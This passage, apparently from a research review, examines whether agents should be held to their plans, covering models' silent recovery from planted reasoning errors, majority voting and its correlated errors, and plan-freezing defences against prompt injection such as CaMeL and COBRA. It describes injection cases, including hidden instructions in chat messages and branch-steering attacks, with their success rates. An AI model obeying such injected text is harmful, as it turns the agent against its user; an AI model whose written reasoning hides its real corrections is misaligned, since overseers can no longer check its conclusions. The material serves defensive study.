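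| Random characters | +6% to +111% |
| A paragraph from Wikipedia | +53% to +665% |
| A wrong step | +9% to +32% |
| A made-up mathematical fact | +11% to +66% |
| The start of reasoning on another topic | +21% to +146% |

(The table omits Phi-4-reasoning-plus, whose reasoning became about five times as long even after a correct step. Its extra length therefore can't be put down to recovery from errors.)

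The smallest model recovered from mistakes much less often than the others. After one wrong step in a logic problem, it answered correctly 63% of the time, and the others 94% to 99.8%. After five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between each, the smallest fell to 46% and the others to between 85% and 99%. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the reasoning. QwQ-32B, a strong model, recovered on 97% of problems when it took over the smallest model's edited reasoning, while the smallest model recovered on 67% when it took over QwQ-32B's.

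Early edits did more damage than late ones. One likely reason is that everything after the edit is deleted, so an early edit leaves less correct work to build on.

These rates are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. Von Recum and colleagues used only the 1,157 problems that every model had already solved, so that they could attribute failures to the edits. On a problem near the limit of its ability, where its reasoning is most likely to be wrong, a model may not know the right step. Some of the "wrong" steps, which another model wrote on request, may also have been right. One example printed in the paper correctly restates a condition from the problem.

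### Expressions of doubt

The study scored only final answers, so its recovery rates include both open and silent recoveries. Many were probably open, because the models tended to question the edited text straight away. After reading the made-up fact, for instance, one wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right". About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning express doubt. That share jumped after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences.

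Doubt was only slightly more common in the chains that reached the right answer. A more direct test added the word "Wait" after the edit. On the logic problems, this raised recovery by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an early switch to another topic, but by less than one point when the edit was a wrong step, where most models had little room to improve.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect, because the rewritten text contained about half the usual share of sentences expressing doubt and the models continued in the same assured style. Most models also stopped sooner. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that removing the doubt weakened the models' ability to correct themselves. Changes in meaning may explain part of the drop in accuracy, since a model used to check samples classified 2–8% of the paraphrases as not equivalent to the original reasoning.

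If this explanation is right, an agent that continues in the style of its plan may be less inclined to question it, because a plan is usually a list of plain instructions with no second thoughts in it.

### Silent recovery, then and now

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a test that inserts a mistake into a model's reasoning, lets the model continue, and records whether its final answer changes. An unchanged answer suggests that the model did not depend on what it had written. But *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that scores for unfaithful reasoning closely track accuracy, so they may partly measure how well a model can answer without the written steps. The test also doesn't distinguish between a model that openly corrects the mistake and one that recovers without mentioning it, since the answer is unchanged in both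 cases.

Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, separated open recoveries from silent ones by reading the responses. They changed a number in correct solutions by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. All three models recovered more often when the number was off by 101 than when it was off by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 made more open recoveries and fewer silent ones, while most of the additional recoveries in the other two models were silent. They conclude that separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery.

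They also found that telling the models to be careful to notice and fix mistakes increased open recoveries in all three and generally reduced silent ones. Holding a model to its latest reasoning would then do less harm, because more of its corrections would be in the text.

More recent models still recover silently. Phan and colleagues gave four small models from 2025 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and planted an arithmetic error at the start of their reasoning. Three models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently in 55–78% of cases and openly in fewer than 6%. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, recovered openly in 43% and silently in 20%. The rates stayed high on newly written problems, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

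A "silent" recovery can still be visible to a reader who compares the reasoning with the final answer. In the duck example, the reasoning ends at $20, but the final answer works through the sum again with 3 + 4 = 7. The model may just be solving the problem a second time. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question, and most of the silent recoveries remained. But the reasoning still contained the 3 and the 4, so the model could have redone the sum from those.

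### A mild form of enforcement

Phan and colleagues also forced the final answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above", and silent recovery fell in every case. The forced opening is the closest these studies come to enforcement, though it only nudges the model towards its reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K, normal | GSM8K, with the phrase | MATH-500, normal | MATH-500, with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
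| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 31.6% | 41.0% | 35.8% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 32.6% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 62.6% | 53.8% | 32.2% |

(MATH-500 is a set of harder maths problems.)

In the three R1 models, adding five words of encouragement after the reasoning had ended removed between 15% and 44% of the recoveries. The rest persisted, as Phan and colleagues stress. The added words came too late to prompt an explicit correction in the reasoning, so the lost recoveries presumably became wrong answers.

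Adding "Wait" during the reasoning cut silent recovery by more than half on GSM8K, which Phan and colleagues attribute to models fixing the error in the text instead. On MATH-500 silent recovery rose slightly, so the cue doesn't always turn silent corrections into open ones.

### Planted mistakes and the model's own

Recovery looks very different when nobody has edited the reasoning. The next table compares the two situations on GSM8K, as shares of all problems.

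| Model | Planted error, silently corrected | Own reasoning wrong, answer right | Own reasoning right, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The figures in the middle column are low partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. But even when a chain ended in a wrong conclusion, the models gave the right answer only about 5–11% of the time. A model can easily do the sum that contains a planted error, but its own errors are more likely to come from a weakness that will probably affect its answer too.

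These figures give a rough estimate of what strict enforcement would do. If every answer had to match the conclusion of the model's reasoning, the model would lose the cases in the middle column and gain those in the last. Accuracy would fall by 1.2 percentage points for R1-8B and by 0.3 or less for the others. With a planted error, the models would lose all their silent recoveries, up to 77 points.

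A model is much more likely to follow a wrong plan (f_b in the earlier formula) when the error is its own. Enforcement therefore adds little harm in these cases. It does most of its harm when something else has corrupted the reasoning, as in plan injection.

An agent might do better than this with its own mistakes, because its tools and surroundings can show it that it was wrong, but it has to notice. *RITE* (2026) tested shopping agents whose tools returned wrong data without an error message. When the agents had to spot the problem themselves, they did so in only 21–34% of cases. Some of those that fetched the data again got the correct version and then replaced it with their own rule of thumb.

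### Which steps influence the answer

An error matters less if it sits in a step that the answer hardly depends on. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this for three small, older models on tasks in arithmetic, logic and bracket matching. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the model's margin, which is how strongly it favours the right answer over the best alternative. Their score for a step is

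100 × (margin with correct step − margin with corrupted step) / |margin with correct step|

A score of 50 means the error halved the margin, and a negative score means the error increased it.

Ye and colleagues report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the reasoning, after which further steps contribute little or even do harm. But in their detailed results, the peak ranges from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16, and it is the last step in two of the nine combinations of model and task. The study's design also makes the effects of late steps hard to interpret, because a small effect could mean that earlier steps had already settled the answer.

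If some late steps have little influence on the answer, an error in one of them is harmless until enforcement makes the answer depend on it. Gemma 2 on the logic task is the clearest case. It was 99% accurate, and corrupting its reasoning increased its margin for the right answer (average score −52.5). Forcing this model's answers to follow its written steps would bring little benefit and some risk.

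### The case against silent recovery

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the correction, so its answer is right but its explanation is false. Yee and colleagues argue that people can't verify a conclusion just by reading such reasoning, which weakens oversight (a later section discusses the value of auditable plans).

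A model that is free to ignore its wrong reasoning may also ignore correct reasoning, though the last column of the table above suggests that this rarely happens in school maths. It can happen far more often when a model has to act, as in the button game described earlier, so enforcement could help much more there.

A developer might want to enforce reasoning only when it is likely to be right. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier that could help. It uses models' internal activity to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. Given one example of each, it ranked the correct one higher 95% of the time. The models' stated confidence was almost useless by comparison, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong reasoning and 4.87 for right.

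Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to fix the errors. Phan and colleagues amplified a similar signal and raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, but the gains on ordinary problems were mostly small. Even if a signal can't be used to repair the reasoning, a developer could use it to decide when to suspend enforcement and ask for a new attempt.

### What training for faithfulness does to accuracy

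Several methods train a model to depend more on its written reasoning. They often have little effect on ordinary accuracy, but that measure can hide that the model recovers less often from mistakes in its reasoning. Akter and colleagues saw this loss only when they corrupted the reasoning.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) show how this can happen in *LIFT*. They replace a step in the model's reasoning with an irrelevant fact, let the model continue, and measure how much less likely its original answer becomes. They then train the model on the continuations in which the replacement had a clear effect. They discard those in which it had little effect because, they note, the model has typically ignored the replacement or corrected itself.

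The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K, with the faithfulness score in brackets. A higher score means that replacing a step makes the original answer less likely.

| Model | Trained on answers only | LIFT | LIFT without correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 50% (1.2) | 41% (1.7) | 24% (2.3) |
| Qwen3-8B | 90% (0.6) | 87% (1.3) | 39% (3.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 90% (0.6) | 90% (1.1) | 77% (1.4) |

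Swaroop and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy from the full method. That claim is fair for the two Qwen models. Mistral-7B improved from 77% to 84% on a set of yes-or-no questions, but its 9-point drop on GSM8K looks real, since the margins of error don't overlap.

The scores are logarithms, so the change for Qwen3-8B is larger than it looks. Replacing a step made the original answer about 1.8 times less likely on average before LIFT and about 3.8 times less likely afterwards. This is the intended result, but it also means that a bad step lowers the chance of a good answer by more.

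The last column shows results for a model trained only to continue from disrupted reasoning. The full method limits the damage by adding the correct answer to the end of many of these disrupted chains. This in effect trains the model to recover silently, which the rest of the method is meant to reduce. That conflict may explain the trade-off between accuracy and faithfulness in the table.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trains models so that the information behind an answer passes through the written reasoning instead of going straight from the question to the answer. This made the reasoning more faithful on maths and code repair, and made shortcuts easier to see in the text. Reasoning that openly shows a shortcut can still be unsound, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, recommend checking that reasoning is sound as well as faithful.

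Training for faithfulness need not discourage all recovery from mistakes. When a model writes that a step was wrong, redoes it and answers accordingly, its answer follows from its reasoning. LIFT discards these examples along with those where the model corrects an error without saying so, because its score is based only on the original answer. A method that kept the open corrections could teach a model to follow its reasoning while still letting it correct mistakes.

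## Does agreement among many samples protect against a wrong plan?

Agreement protects against a wrong plan only if most samples would be right on their own and their mistakes are largely independent. If most samples are wrong, voting makes the agent wrong more often than relying on a single sample would. An agent's samples also tend to be wrong together, because they come from the same model and often from the same plan.

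### How self-consistency works

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), by Wang, Wei and colleagues, introduced self-consistency, which takes the most common answer among several samples. They gave the model a few worked examples with each question, sampled many chains of thought, and counted only the final answers.

Voting over many samples is meant to work because many lines of reasoning lead to the right answer, while mistakes lead to different wrong ones. With 40 samples, Google's PaLM 540B scored 74.4% on GSM8K, up from 56.5% with a single chain of thought. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for the response made almost no difference (74.1%). The model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, so the weights did little to distinguish them.

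*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls majority voting the simplest way to improve a model's answers by using more computation when the model runs. Developers also hold votes among different models, and some use the most common answer as a training signal.

### When a majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of five independent samples is right with probability p. The majority is right when at least three samples are, which has probability

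10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five samples are right. If p is 0.6, they are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right with probability 0.683. If p is 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.317. More samples widen this gap. With 21, the probability is 0.826 when p is 0.6 and 0.174 when p is 0.4.

A large margin can be a bad sign. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that a majority is right as 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^d), where p is the chance that each vote is right and d is the margin in votes. If p is 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time. But if p is 0.4, a unanimous vote of five is right only about 12% of the time. The developer usually doesn't know p for the question at hand, so they can't tell from the margin alone which case applies.

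The right answer can win with far less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered across many answers, but it loses if one wrong answer is more popular. Suppose a model names the correct refundable fare in 30% of samples and Flex, a wrong answer, in 40%, with the rest spread over other fares. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among hundreds would almost always choose Flex.

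### Voting on plans and voting on actions

A developer can have the model write several plans from scratch and keep the most common one, or keep a single plan and vote on each action under it. Only the first method tests the plan, because in the second every sample is generated with the instruction "choose the Flex fare" already in the context.

Suppose a task depends on one action with two options, and the right option is the one that serves the user, even if the plan calls for the other. The agent samples the right action with probability 0.8 if its plan is right and 0.3 if its plan is wrong. A majority vote among five samples raises the first probability to 0.942 and lowers the second to 0.163.

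If 80% of plans are right, the success rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70 without a vote and 0.8 × 0.942 + 0.2 × 0.163 = 0.786 with one. If only 30% of plans are right, voting lowers the success rate from 0.45 to about 0.40.

The vote acts as enforcement here, because it makes the agent follow a wrong plan 84% of the time instead of 70%. The agent's success rate under a wrong plan drops from 30% to 16.3%, which is amplification. This happens even when 80% of plans are right and the overall success rate rises. With more votes, the agent would eventually succeed under every right plan and fail under every wrong one, so its overall success rate would approach the share of plans that are right.

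Voting on actions does not always favour the plan, though. If the refund notice is so prominent that 60% of actions sampled under the wrong plan are right, a majority vote of five will be right 68% of the time. A checker that selects actions for matching the plan would discard the right ones.

The next table adds votes on the plan. It assumes that the task has two possible plans and that each newly written plan has the same probability of being right, independently of the others.

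| | Each plan right with probability 0.8 | Each plan right with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, one action | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| One plan, five votes on the action | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| Five votes on the plan, one action | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Five votes on each | 0.90 | 0.29 |

Voting on both gives the best result when plans are usually right and the worst when they are usually wrong. Voting on the plan therefore doesn't protect against a wrong plan on tasks the model tends to misunderstand.

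Voting on plans is also difficult in practice, because self-consistency needs answers that can be matched exactly and two plans rarely use the same words. A developer can get around this by voting on one decision in the plan, such as which fare to buy.

The assumption that the plans' errors are independent is a bigger problem. Suppose the model always plans correctly on 80% of tasks and, on each of the other 20%, makes the same mistake every time. All five plans then agree on every task, and the vote is still wrong on 20% of them.

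### Why samples make the same mistakes

A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows that extra votes average out the differences between samples but don't remove the effect of what they have in common (S). If p(S) is the chance that each sample is right given S, then as the number of samples grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches the chance that p(S) is below one half.

For an agent, S can include:

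- The model: every sample starts with the same mistaken beliefs, such as the one about Flex fares.
- The prompt: an ambiguous request or a missing fact can mislead every sample in the same way.
- A manipulated context: an attacker who edits the stored plan changes what every sample reads. If the edit makes each sample more likely than not to choose the attacker's fare, more votes make that choice more certain.

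Correlation also limits how much each extra vote adds. *Odds Law* gives the effective number of independent votes among n samples as n/(1 + (n − 1)γ), where γ is the correlation between votes. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand votes are equivalent to only about ten independent ones.

### How strongly errors correlate

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to questions that need a rough numerical estimate. Across questions, the errors of two samples from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, so 30 samples were worth about 1.1 independent ones. For samples from different models, the correlation was 0.591, so 30 were worth about 1.65.

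The samples were independent in the sense that, on any given question, they scattered randomly around the model's typical answer. But that typical answer was often far from the truth, and averaging can't remove an error that every sample contains. Averaging 30 samples reduced the error of a single sample by a median of 1.7%. If the samples had not erred in the same direction, the reduction would have been 74–79%. These figures come from averaging small models' estimates, so they don't apply directly to votes between plans.

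Different models also share mistakes on multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

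When models make the same mistakes, a vote among them can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, so the correct answer lost the vote on about 14% of them.

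Developers also use panels of models as judges, and the models on these panels share errors too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models from one company. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasts by three older models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

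These correlations depend on the task and on how researchers measure them, so they can't be ranked against each other. But all are too high to treat each vote as independent evidence.

### Training on the majority answer

Developers can also build the vote into training. In *TTRL*, short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a model on questions without using the correct answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. A response earns a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 otherwise. This process repeats after each update to the model, so the labels can improve as the model does.

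Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. It became more accurate with one sample than it had originally been with a vote among 64 samples. Its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Llama 3.1 8B gained less, rising from 4.6% to 10.0% on AIME 2024.

This worked even though the first majority answers on AIME, which served as labels, were right only 37% of the time. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits", where a wrong label still gives a wrong response the correct reward. If the right answer is 3, the label is 2 and the model answers 5, the response correctly earns 0. Because the model's wrong answers were widely scattered, 92% of the rewards were correct despite the poor labels. That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because whenever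 the label is wrong, every response that earns a 1 is wrong and any correct response earns 0.

### When training entrenches wrong answers

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) derives how the most common answer comes to dominate. Training to completion with that answer as a fixed label would multiply its odds by a constant, e^(1/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose the constant is 3. An answer that starts with 40% of the samples would have 67% after one such round, 86% after two and 95% after three. Real updates raise the odds by less, but they do so whether the answer is right or wrong.

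The penalty for minority answers grows as agreement increases. *JURY-RL* (2026) analyses a common training method that scales each reward by how much the rewards vary within the group. When 90% of responses agree, each agreeing response gets a score of +0.33 and each dissenting one gets −3. If a dissenting response is correct, training strongly discourages it.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems across three models and two benchmarks. The models got worse on 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7%. Most of the improvement came from answering more reliably on problems they could already solve. The overall score can hide the damage. Llama 3.2 3B rose from 43.9% to 52.1% on MATH-500 even though it got worse on 53.8% of the problems. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B,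 got worse on only 0.8%, because most of its majority answers were already right.

Training often settles on an answer early. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one option reached 95% probability. When they kept training on some sets of questions, none of the 1,792 decided questions switched to another answer. When two answers started out close, chance differences in the first few groups of samples could determine which one won.

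Training for long enough can also make the whole model collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) found that training on majority answers at first worked about as well as training on correct ones. On the hardest of their three training sets, accuracy peaked after about 400–600 steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every question, which guarantees full agreement. In an example from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 g of sucrose but gives 0 as its final answer. All its other samples also answered 0, so it earned the full reward.

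Some evidence also favours the method. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that a wrong label does little harm when a model trains on many varied problems at once. Each update combines the effects of all the problems, so unrelated errors tend to cancel out. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the correct rewards left the direction of the update unchanged, but reversing a similar share by a common rule based on response length pointed the update away from the correct direction.

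The model also improved on problems it had not trained on. Its majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems before it trained on votes, and right on 13 of those afterward. But its majority accuracy on all of MATH-500 rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% after training on correct answers.

These results are compatible with the damage that Lin and colleagues found. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model returns to the same problems repeatedly, as TTRL does in its 80 passes through AIME 2024. They also used a different model and only 20 training steps.

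The size of the training set also matters. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a model trained on 128 problems or fewer remained stable, while one trained on 512 or more collapsed. In one test with 32 problems, nearly all the initial majority answers were wrong. The model settled on wrong answers to those problems but still improved on others. This might be acceptable to a developer who cares about general ability, but not to someone who needs correct answers to those 32 problems.

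The equivalent for an agent would be to train it on its most common plan. This could make good planning habits more reliable, but on tasks the agent usually misunderstands, it would remove the occasional right plan that a later check could have selected.

### Making the votes more independent

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more varied, changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Three rounds of debate among the samples reduced disagreement by 93% but left the shared error unchanged, so agreement after debate is weak evidence that a plan is right.

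Giving each sample different information is more promising. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) classifies speakers at council meetings with three classifiers that use the same model but receive different inputs. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier. A developer could similarly give each planner different documents, or have each start from the user's request without seeing an earlier plan. Starting from the request would also keep an edit to the stored plan from affecting every vote. The competing plans that raised DeepSeek's success in simulated household tasks helped for a different reason, which is that the agent tried each plan and compared the results.

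Using different models helps mainly when they are about equally good. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% relative to teams that each used only one model, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) similarly found that, among 67 more recent models, a mixed group did better than repeated samples from one model of the same quality, but combining models rarely beat the best one.

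Chen also points out that no vote among models can be right if every model is wrong. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted a rate of only 2.3%, so a developer who relies on them may underestimate how often all the models fail together.

### Checking answers instead of counting them

An external check, such as running code against tests or using a proof checker, can reject a popular answer because it uses information from outside the vote. In *JURY-RL*, a vote selects a candidate answer, and a formal proof determines whether it earns the reward. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a tool's result to the vote so that a popular false answer can lose.

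In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, training with correct answers raised majority accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for training with votes, which suggests how much a perfect check could help. Even a model's own check can help if checking is much easier than solving. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* tests this on a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A small model that had already learned to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% by training on its own verdicts.

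When no check is available, a developer can at least slow training on disputed questions. Lin and colleagues give smaller rewards while the majority answer keeps changing, preserve some credit for common minority answers, and skip many updates once a disputed question has settled. With these changes, the share of problems on which Llama 3.2 3B got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The method doesn't check whether the majority answer is right, so the model still settles on some wrong answers.

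The booking agent can check its fare by reading the conditions page, but a check can only catch an error in the part of the plan it covers. Confirming that the ticket is refundable won't reveal that the agent has chosen the wrong date.

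## Does fixing the plan in advance stop prompt injection?

Fixing the plan in advance stops injected text from adding steps to it, provided the agent wrote the plan from trusted input and can act only through it. An attacker can still influence the values the planned steps use. If the plan was already corrupt when the agent committed to it, the same mechanism prevents changes to the corrupt plan.

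This defence is enforcement used for security. In the earlier formula, it raises both f_g, the chance that the agent follows a right plan, and f_b, the chance that it follows a wrong one, towards 1.

### What freezing protects

The defence builds on the strict plan-then-execute design described earlier. A planner model receives only the user's request and the list of available tools, and ordinary software carries out its plan. When a step requires interpreting outside text, the software passes the text to a second model, which has no tools and cannot change the plan. The developer Simon Willison proposed this split, called the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023.

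Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, define two security properties for such an agent:

- Control-flow integrity: every action the agent takes belongs to the plan it fixed beforehand.
- Data-flow integrity: untrusted material cannot decide which branch of the plan the agent takes, or supply critical values such as the recipient of a payment.

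Freezing the plan is meant to provide control-flow integrity, but it does not provide data-flow integrity. *PlanGuard* (2026) divides attacks along similar lines. Some make the agent call a tool the task didn't require, while others make it call the right tool with a harmful value, for example to delete a system folder instead of a temporary one.

### One frozen plan, step by step

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a short example of a frozen plan. An agent in a workplace chat has to tell Bob about a meeting, and its plan has three steps:

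1. Read the messages in the "general" channel. Other people wrote them, so the software marks them as untrusted.
2. Have the second model find Bob's email address in the messages. The model must return an email address and nothing else, and the software marks the address as untrusted too.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

Suppose one message contains hidden instructions to send out private files. The planner never reads that message. The second model reads it but has no tools, and no step of the plan sends files, so the instructions fail however persuasive they are.

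An attacker who only wants to receive Bob's message has a better chance. If something in the channel leads the second model to return the attacker's address, the third step sends the message there, even though the agent has followed its plan exactly.

A developer could add a rule that messages may go only to addresses from a trusted source. But in this plan the address always comes from the channel, so the rule would block the message even when every post is honest. The user would have to supply the address instead.

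### CaMeL and what it costs

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which combines a frozen plan with rules of this kind. The planner writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call.

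*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested CaMeL on the banking, workplace chat and travel parts of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The next table pools the results from all three parts under the benchmark's standard attack.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
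|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63% | 28% | 50% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89% | 39% | 23% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70% | 40% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

(The figures for completed tasks come from runs without an attack.)

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on Gemini but more than halved the number of tasks Gemini completed. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted this attack, so CaMeL brought no measurable gain in security, but it still lowered the model's task completion rate by 30 percentage points.

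Ma and colleagues also had another model rewrite the attacks repeatedly, using only feedback on whether they had worked. This made little difference to CaMeL, which let through at most about 2% of attacks on any of the five models tested. Its checks depend on where a value came from, so rewording the text doesn't help. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, blocked every standard attack on GPT-4o mini but let through 28% of the rewritten ones.

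How much fixing the plan reduces task completion depends partly on the planner. With CaMeL, GPT-4o mini completed 26% of tasks and the newer GPT-5.4 mini completed 53%. All five models are small or inexpensive, so the drop might be smaller with the best current models.

Tool documentation matters too, because the planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before it has seen any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that reasonable performance required adding each tool's output format to its description. The original CaMeL evaluation needed the same addition.

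Better planners and documentation won't help when the necessary steps are in outside text. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page. The agent cannot plan those steps without reading the page, and once it plans from the page, anyone who can edit the page can direct it.

Ma and colleagues found that such open-ended requests were also the easiest to attack. Without a defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open, compared with 43.3% of cases where the request specified everything. Freezing the plan therefore rules out some of the riskiest tasks, including ones the user wants done.

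### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL checks each call as the agent makes it, so it may not detect until the last step that the plan breaks a rule. CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the first step. It maps every order in which the plan's steps could run, then uses a standard verification program to test the map against the rules.

Under one rule, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after a security team approves. If the plan lacks the approval step, the verifier returns the sequence of steps that breaks the rule, and the planner uses it to repair the plan. Most enforcement doesn't check the plan itself, as this does. But the verifier finds only errors that violate a written rule. A plan to buy a non-refundable ticket would pass unless a rule required refundable ones.

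### Plans with many branches

Fixing a plan in advance is harder when the agent operates a computer through its screen, because the planner cannot know what will appear there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) has the planner prepare for many possibilities, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. The resulting plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, agents with these plans kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

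The branches also give attackers a new way to attack the agent. An attacker who cannot add a step to the plan may still be able to mislead the agent about what is on the screen, so that it takes a harmful branch already in the plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks to test whether fixing the plan in advance stops prompt injection. Attacks succeeded in 94.4% of cases against a ReAct agent and in 89.5% against an agent with a frozen plan, so freezing the plan alone hardly helped. In nine of the cases, the attack tried to introduce an action from outside the plan, which freezing should prevent, but eight of these attacks still succeeded. This is probably because the same planned click can open a tab or confirm a transfer, depending on what is under the pointer.

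Their own system, COBRA, fixes in advance which websites, tools and values each branch may use. It enforces these limits on the requests that leave the computer, where the effect of a click becomes visible. If a task needs a critical value that no trusted source can provide, COBRA prompts the user for it. The planner also generates five plans and merges them into one that keeps their alternatives. This preserves a useful fallback that appears in only one of the five, which voting among the plans could have discarded.

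COBRA stopped every attack and kept 97% of the task performance of the agent that had only a frozen plan. The perfect score is partly due to the benchmark's scoring, which counts an attack as successful when its action breaks the limits in force at that step, and COBRA is designed to enforce those limits. Four benchmarks by other researchers contained 1,312 attacks, and COBRA stopped all 1,259 that were of the kinds it was designed for. It completed every task when there was no attack and 79% of tasks when there was one.

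### What the proof guarantees

Benchmarks cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) proves a guarantee that covers every attack within stated limits. The proof assistant Isabelle checked every step of the proof.

The guarantee compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both run the same plan under the same monitor (software that allows or blocks each tool call), but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it has no leaks that the reference agent doesn't also have.

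A pair of secrets leaks if an attacker can send the agent the same material in two runs, one with each secret, and tell the secrets apart because the agent behaves differently. Any pair that leaks from the real agent must also leak from the reference agent for some input from the attacker.

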